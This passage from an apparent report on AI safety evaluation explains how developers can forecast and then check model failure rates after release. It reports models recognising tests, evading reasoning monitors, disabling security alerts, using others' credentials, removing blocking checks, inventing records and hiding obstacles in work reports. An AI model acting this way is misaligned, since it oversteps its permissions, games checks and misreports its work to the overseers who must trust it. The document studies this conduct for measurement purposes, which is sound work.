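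Independent adaptive testing can reduce this risk, because outside testers bring different ideas and can respond to what the model does. Using two independent teams also gives the developer a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. If one team finds n₁ kinds of failure, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

A developer can estimate how many kinds of failure a model has from the overlap between two teams' findings, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the teams find 30 and 20 kinds of failure, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. Together they have found 44, so about 56 remain. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all the failures are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and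 the estimated total too low, so 56 is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

These remedies help much less against a model that can recognise when the stakes are real. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists partial remedies for this, such as making tests more like deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations during training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. Blind audits would also be more informative if they included models trained to hide their goals. For now, a developer can forecast the rate of hidden misbehaviour only by assuming that the model acts the same way in tests and in deployment. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can catch a misaligned model by giving it an apparent chance to cause harm unnoticed, but a model that declines the chance may be well aligned or may have recognised the test.

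## Stating a forecast and checking it after release

Any forecast based on tests assumes that the model will behave in deployment much as it did in the tests. A developer can check this assumption after release, but only for failures that leave a trace in the deployment records, and only if the forecast was specific enough for those records to contradict it.

### The 400-case example with ordinary traffic added

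The hypothetical set of 400 cases gave an estimated failure rate of 0.27%, but it included only 100 ordinary requests, so the true rate could have been another 2.7 percentage points higher. Suppose the tester replaces those 100 requests with a random sample of 10,000 ordinary conversations from recent traffic, replays them with the new model, and finds 4 failures. Ordinary conversations make up 90% of traffic, so a 0.04% failure rate among them adds 0.036 percentage points, raising the estimate to about 0.31%.

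| Stratum | Failures | Share of traffic | Contribution to the rate | Standard error of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break the safeguards | 20 of 100 | 0.1% | 0.020 points | 0.004 points |
| Plain requests for prohibited material | 8 of 100 | 0.9% | 0.072 points | 0.024 points |
| Sensitive but legitimate topics | 2 of 100 | 9% | 0.180 points | 0.126 points |
| Ordinary requests | 4 of 10,000 | 90% | 0.036 points | 0.018 points |

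The estimate has hardly changed, but the upper bound on the contribution from ordinary requests has dropped from 2.7 percentage points to about 0.08. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from sensitive topics. With 2 failures in 100 cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate on those topics is about 0.2% to 7%, which contributes 0.02 to 0.63 points to the overall rate. With the other strata included, the interval for the overall rate is roughly 0.14% to 0.77%.

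The tester can also use the last column to decide where to sample next. The standard error of the whole estimate is 0.13 points, the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors. Another 1,000 attempts to break the safeguards or 1,000 ordinary conversations would leave it at 0.13, but 1,000 more cases on sensitive topics would cut it to about 0.05, provided the failure rate there stays near 2%.

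Testing more cases won't fix every error in the estimate. If sensitive topics actually make up 12% of traffic, and ordinary requests correspondingly less, the estimate rises to 0.37%, and the tester can learn this only by classifying more traffic. A person also needs to read the four ordinary failures, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 2,500 would produce four flags in 10,000 replies from a model that never fails.

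### What a forecast should contain

A forecast has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and "0.31%" alone isn't. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that people read safety evaluations as biologists read laboratory papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In her example, a model is tested on finding errors added to a published laboratory protocol. A good score doesn't show directly that the model could help a user work out why a real experiment failed. Similarly, a developer who has graded only single replies shouldn't forecast how many people will come to harm.

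A usable version of the forecast might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Advice that would probably injure someone who followed it |
| Population | Replies in the consumer chat product, to users who allow the developer to use their data |
| Excluded cases | Business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments |
| Period | The first 30 days after release |
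| Model version | A dated version, with the standing instructions and filters in place on release day |
| Grader | A named model with frozen instructions, plus human grades for 500 randomly chosen replies |
| Rate and uncertainty | 0.31% of replies, with a 95% interval of 0.14% to 0.77% |
| Result that would count against it | A rate outside that interval in a random sample of 20,000 replies |

With 20,000 replies, the observed rate would have a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a result well outside the interval. The interval is wide, and a developer who wants a forecast that is easier to refute should test the extra 1,000 sensitive cases before publishing it.

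The unit of a forecast needs particular care because failure rates per message and per conversation can differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.856 in long simulated conversations about self-harm. The card says the evaluation checks whether any reply in a conversation breaks the rules, but it defines the score as the share of messages that don't. If each message had an independent 14.4% chance of failing, about 79% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one failure.

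The developer should also make the forecast's date verifiable, for instance by publishing the forecast or leaving a copy with an outside body before release. Otherwise people can easily misremember having expected whatever happened.

### Why attacks need their own statement

In the example, attempts to break the safeguards make up 0.1% of traffic. Suppose someone publishes an attack that always works, and every attacker adopts it. The success rate in that stratum rises from 20% to 100%, but the overall failure rate rises only from 0.31% to 0.39%, well inside the forecast interval. The developer could truthfully report that the forecast had held, even though the safeguards no longer stopped any attacks.

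A forecaster can learn almost nothing about attackers from an average rate, or about ordinary users from an attack success rate. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its self-harm conversations, which it built around cases that earlier models handled badly, don't represent average traffic.

The statement about attacks should specify the testers' skill and time, and checking it doesn't require a random sample. If the claim is that a skilled team can't achieve a certain goal in 40 hours, one team that does it in 10 is enough to refute it. A developer is more likely to find such a case through complaints, public reports of attacks or a new team of testers than in a sample of 20,000 replies, which would contain about 20 attempts.

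### Scoring the forecast

In this invented example, a developer forecasts the rates of three kinds of failure per 100,000 replies, then grades 100,000 replies after release.

| Failure | Last model | Forecast | Observed | Forecast's error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a source | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Harassment | 40 | 90 | 100 | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
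| Falsely claiming to have finished | 200 | 150 | 190 | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether each behavior changed in the predicted direction. The forecast was wrong about invented sources, which became more common instead of rarer, and right about harassment. It also counts as right about false claims of finishing, but chance could easily produce a fall from 200 to 190, so that result is not evidence that the forecast was accurate. The developer should decide before release how large a change must be to count.

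The *multiplicative error* is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. For invented sources, it is 50/20, or 2.5. Dividing puts rare and common failures on the same scale, which is useful when one failure is a hundred times as common as another. But the ratio doesn't show how many people each error affects, since forecasting 2 and observing 5 gives the same 2.5 as forecasting 200 and observing 500.

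When failure counts are small, chance alone can produce large forecast errors. To account for this, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card plots the band in which about 90% of errors would fall if the simulated and real rates were identical. If two samples are each expected to contain five failures, their rates will differ by a factor of roughly 2.8 or more about one time in ten by chance. With 200 expected failures in each, the factor falls to roughly 1.2.

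The *log score* asks how probable the forecast made the result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader finds *K* failures in *N* replies, then, leaving out a constant that is the same for every forecast:

log score = K ln(p) + (N − K) ln(1 − p)

Higher scores are better. Compared with assuming no change from the last model, the forecast in the table scores about 10 points lower on invented sources, 31 higher on harassment and 5 lower on false claims of finishing. Overall it scores 16 points higher, even though its predicted rate was further off in two of the three categories. The reverse happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, which were better in slightly more than half of the categories but worse on average. A developer should choose the main score in advance, since the choice can determine which forecast comes out ahead.

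Whichever score the developer uses, it matters whether the forecast was more accurate than simply reusing the last model's failure rate. If failure rates typically change by a factor of 1.3 from one model to the next, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 on average is less accurate than the old rates.

The log score can heavily penalize a single-number forecast because it treats that number as certain. If the true rate were exactly 20 per 100,000, the chance of observing exactly 50 failures would be about 8 in a billion. If the developer had instead given a 50% chance to a true rate of 20, and 25% each to 10 and 40, the forecast would have given a result of 50 a probability of 0.44%. Including this uncertainty lowers the score only a little when the central guess is right. If the grader had found exactly 20 failures, the spread-out forecast would have given that result a probability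 of 4.5%, compared with 8.9% for the single number.

Zeros need special treatment. If a replay finds no failures and the developer forecasts a rate of zero, a single real failure makes both the multiplicative error and the penalty on the log score infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid infinite ratios by *smoothing*, which means replacing K/N with:

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

A replay of 100,000 conversations with no failures then gives a smoothed rate of 0.5 per 100,000. If 100,000 real replies contain 3 failures, their smoothed rate is 3.5 per 100,000, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 7. If the replay had covered only 1,000 conversations and found no failures, the forecast would have been 50 per 100,000, which is too high by a factor of about 14. A smoothed zero from a small sample mostly reflects the sample size, so the developer would do better to publish it as an upper bound.

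These scores cover only failures that someone has already listed, so the developer also needs to audit real conversations after release for new kinds of misbehaviour.

### When the system changes after release

A forecast describes a model together with its standing instructions, filters and users, and all of these can change within the 30 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes the company has made since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI has restructured its research systems and now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. These are sensible responses to a serious incident, but a forecast made in June would have described a different system.

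Changes to safeguards can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a developer forecasts 20 failures per 100,000 replies, and the model produces 50. In the first week, the developer adds a filter that blocks 60% of the failures. Users then see 20, and the forecast appears perfect. If the model had produced 20 as forecast, users would have seen 8, and the forecast would have appeared wrong by a factor of 2.5. The developer can separate the model's failure rate from the filter's effect by grading replies both before and after the filter.

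A developer who has kept the strata can more easily separate the effect of a change in traffic from other errors in the forecast. Suppose the observed rate in the 400-case example is 0.51%, and attempts to break the safeguards have grown from 0.1% to 1.1% of traffic, replacing ordinary requests. Putting the new shares into the old formula also gives 0.51%. The forecast rates for each stratum were therefore right and the forecast of traffic was wrong, so the developer should spend the next month's effort on predicting who will use the model.

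To detect changes that nobody recorded, the developer can rerun the same few thousand conversations on the live system every week. If the failure rate on these conversations shifts by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed. If it stays steady while the failure rate in real use rises, the likely cause is a change in what users are asking.

Measurement methods can also change. Changes to OpenAI's simulation ruled out a fair check of its GPT-5.5 forecasts, and the severity levels for coding agents in its GPT-5.6 card aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Keeping the old pipeline running until the check is over would make the measurements comparable.

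Even with a frozen grader, measured rates can be misleading because a new model can be harder to grade. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. If a grader catches 90% of one model's lies and 60% of the next one's, the measured rate of lying will fall by a third even if both models lie equally often.

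### Whether users get the model that was tested

The developer knows when it has changed the model, but an outsider checking a published forecast must first confirm that the model behind the company's interface is the one the forecast was about.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six companies that host other developers' models. It looked for a *chain of custody*, a documented link from a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. This required a versioned name for the tested model, a version identifier that users can see when they call the served model, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or limit the old claims. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements.

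The same audit included four small experiments on live systems. Behaviour varied with the kind of response, between services offering the same DeepSeek V3 model, between languages on one service, and over 30 days of repeated identical prompts. The experiments don't establish the cause. A host might have compressed the model to save money, changed a filter, or done neither, and an outsider can't tell which without a chain of custody. The missing documentation also doesn't show that any provider secretly swapped its model.

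A related audit, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), scored the practices of nine companies that serve their own models and of seven hosts. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, and all nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. But only five document a name that users can pin to a fixed version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general name refers to. OpenAI earned 62% of the available points, Anthropic 54%, Google 49%, DeepSeek 41% and Meta 22%. One person did the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so the small gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of a real difference.

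The most obvious mistake is to rely on a general model name, which can refer to different versions over time. According to Anthropic's documentation, such names point to a recommended version and "update over time". Google's automatic names similarly point to the latest stable Gemini model. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several versions of its model since May 2024. Someone who compared deepseek-chat test results from one year with records from the next might be comparing two different models.

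Outsiders should therefore use a dated version wherever one exists and record the date of every test. This fixes only the model, because the provider can still change the instructions, filters or search tools around it. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes a model's output less random, but it doesn't guarantee that the same version will answer tomorrow. Legal terms could also discourage independent tests, since six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or some competitive uses.

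Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose a change, or repeat their tests, if the change gives the system new capabilities, shifts its measured behaviour or replaces an important component. They also want legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. The trigger based on measured behaviour would be the most useful for a forecast, because it would apply even when nobody could say which component caused the shift.

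### OpenAI's three sources of evidence

OpenAI says it combines fixed tests, observation of models in use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Each can supply a different part of a forecast.

Fixed tests give every model the same cases, so they are useful for comparing models. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests are designed to bring out misbehaviour it already knows about, and that models may recognise them as tests.

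Observation comes closest to measuring a rate. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and monitors its staff's use of its models. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Few testers would have thought to write that case. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own researchers, so it may not apply to customers.

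Replaying fixed conversations makes such comparisons easier, but OpenAI warns that flaws in the simulated tool responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

Auditing agents have a large computing budget and can change a task, watch what the model does and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These findings show that such failures are possible, but their number depends on how long and how cleverly the agents search, so it isn't a failure rate. When a search finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the agents are at finding failures. OpenAI turns some confirmed findings into fixed tests, and a developer could add those failures to the list it forecasts for the next model.

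These kinds of evidence can differ and still all be correct. If an auditing agent gets a model to use a stolen password after 300 attempts, but the model never does so in 50,000 ordinary tasks, the forecast for ordinary use can still be close to zero. The auditing result belongs in the statement about attacks and unusual conditions.

Some of OpenAI's published results are already forecasts that someone could score. For example, the GPT-5.6 card predicts a fall in false claims of completed work, and it also gives rates per 100,000 replies. The main alignment findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi quotes them, are harder to score because they compare test results and don't specify a rate in real use, a population or a period. In these findings, the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known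 obstacles when reporting their work.

OpenAI could easily turn the finding about obstacles into a forecast. It could predict that, in a random sample of 50,000 coding sessions from the first month, GPT-6.2 Astra will hide a known obstacle at least 1.2 times as often as GPT-6 Astra did in comparable sessions, according to the same grader. People would need to check the grader's judgments for each model, because OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. The date of the sample also matters, because OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that the refusals had become easier to break. Any attack results from before that adjustment come from versions that users never had.
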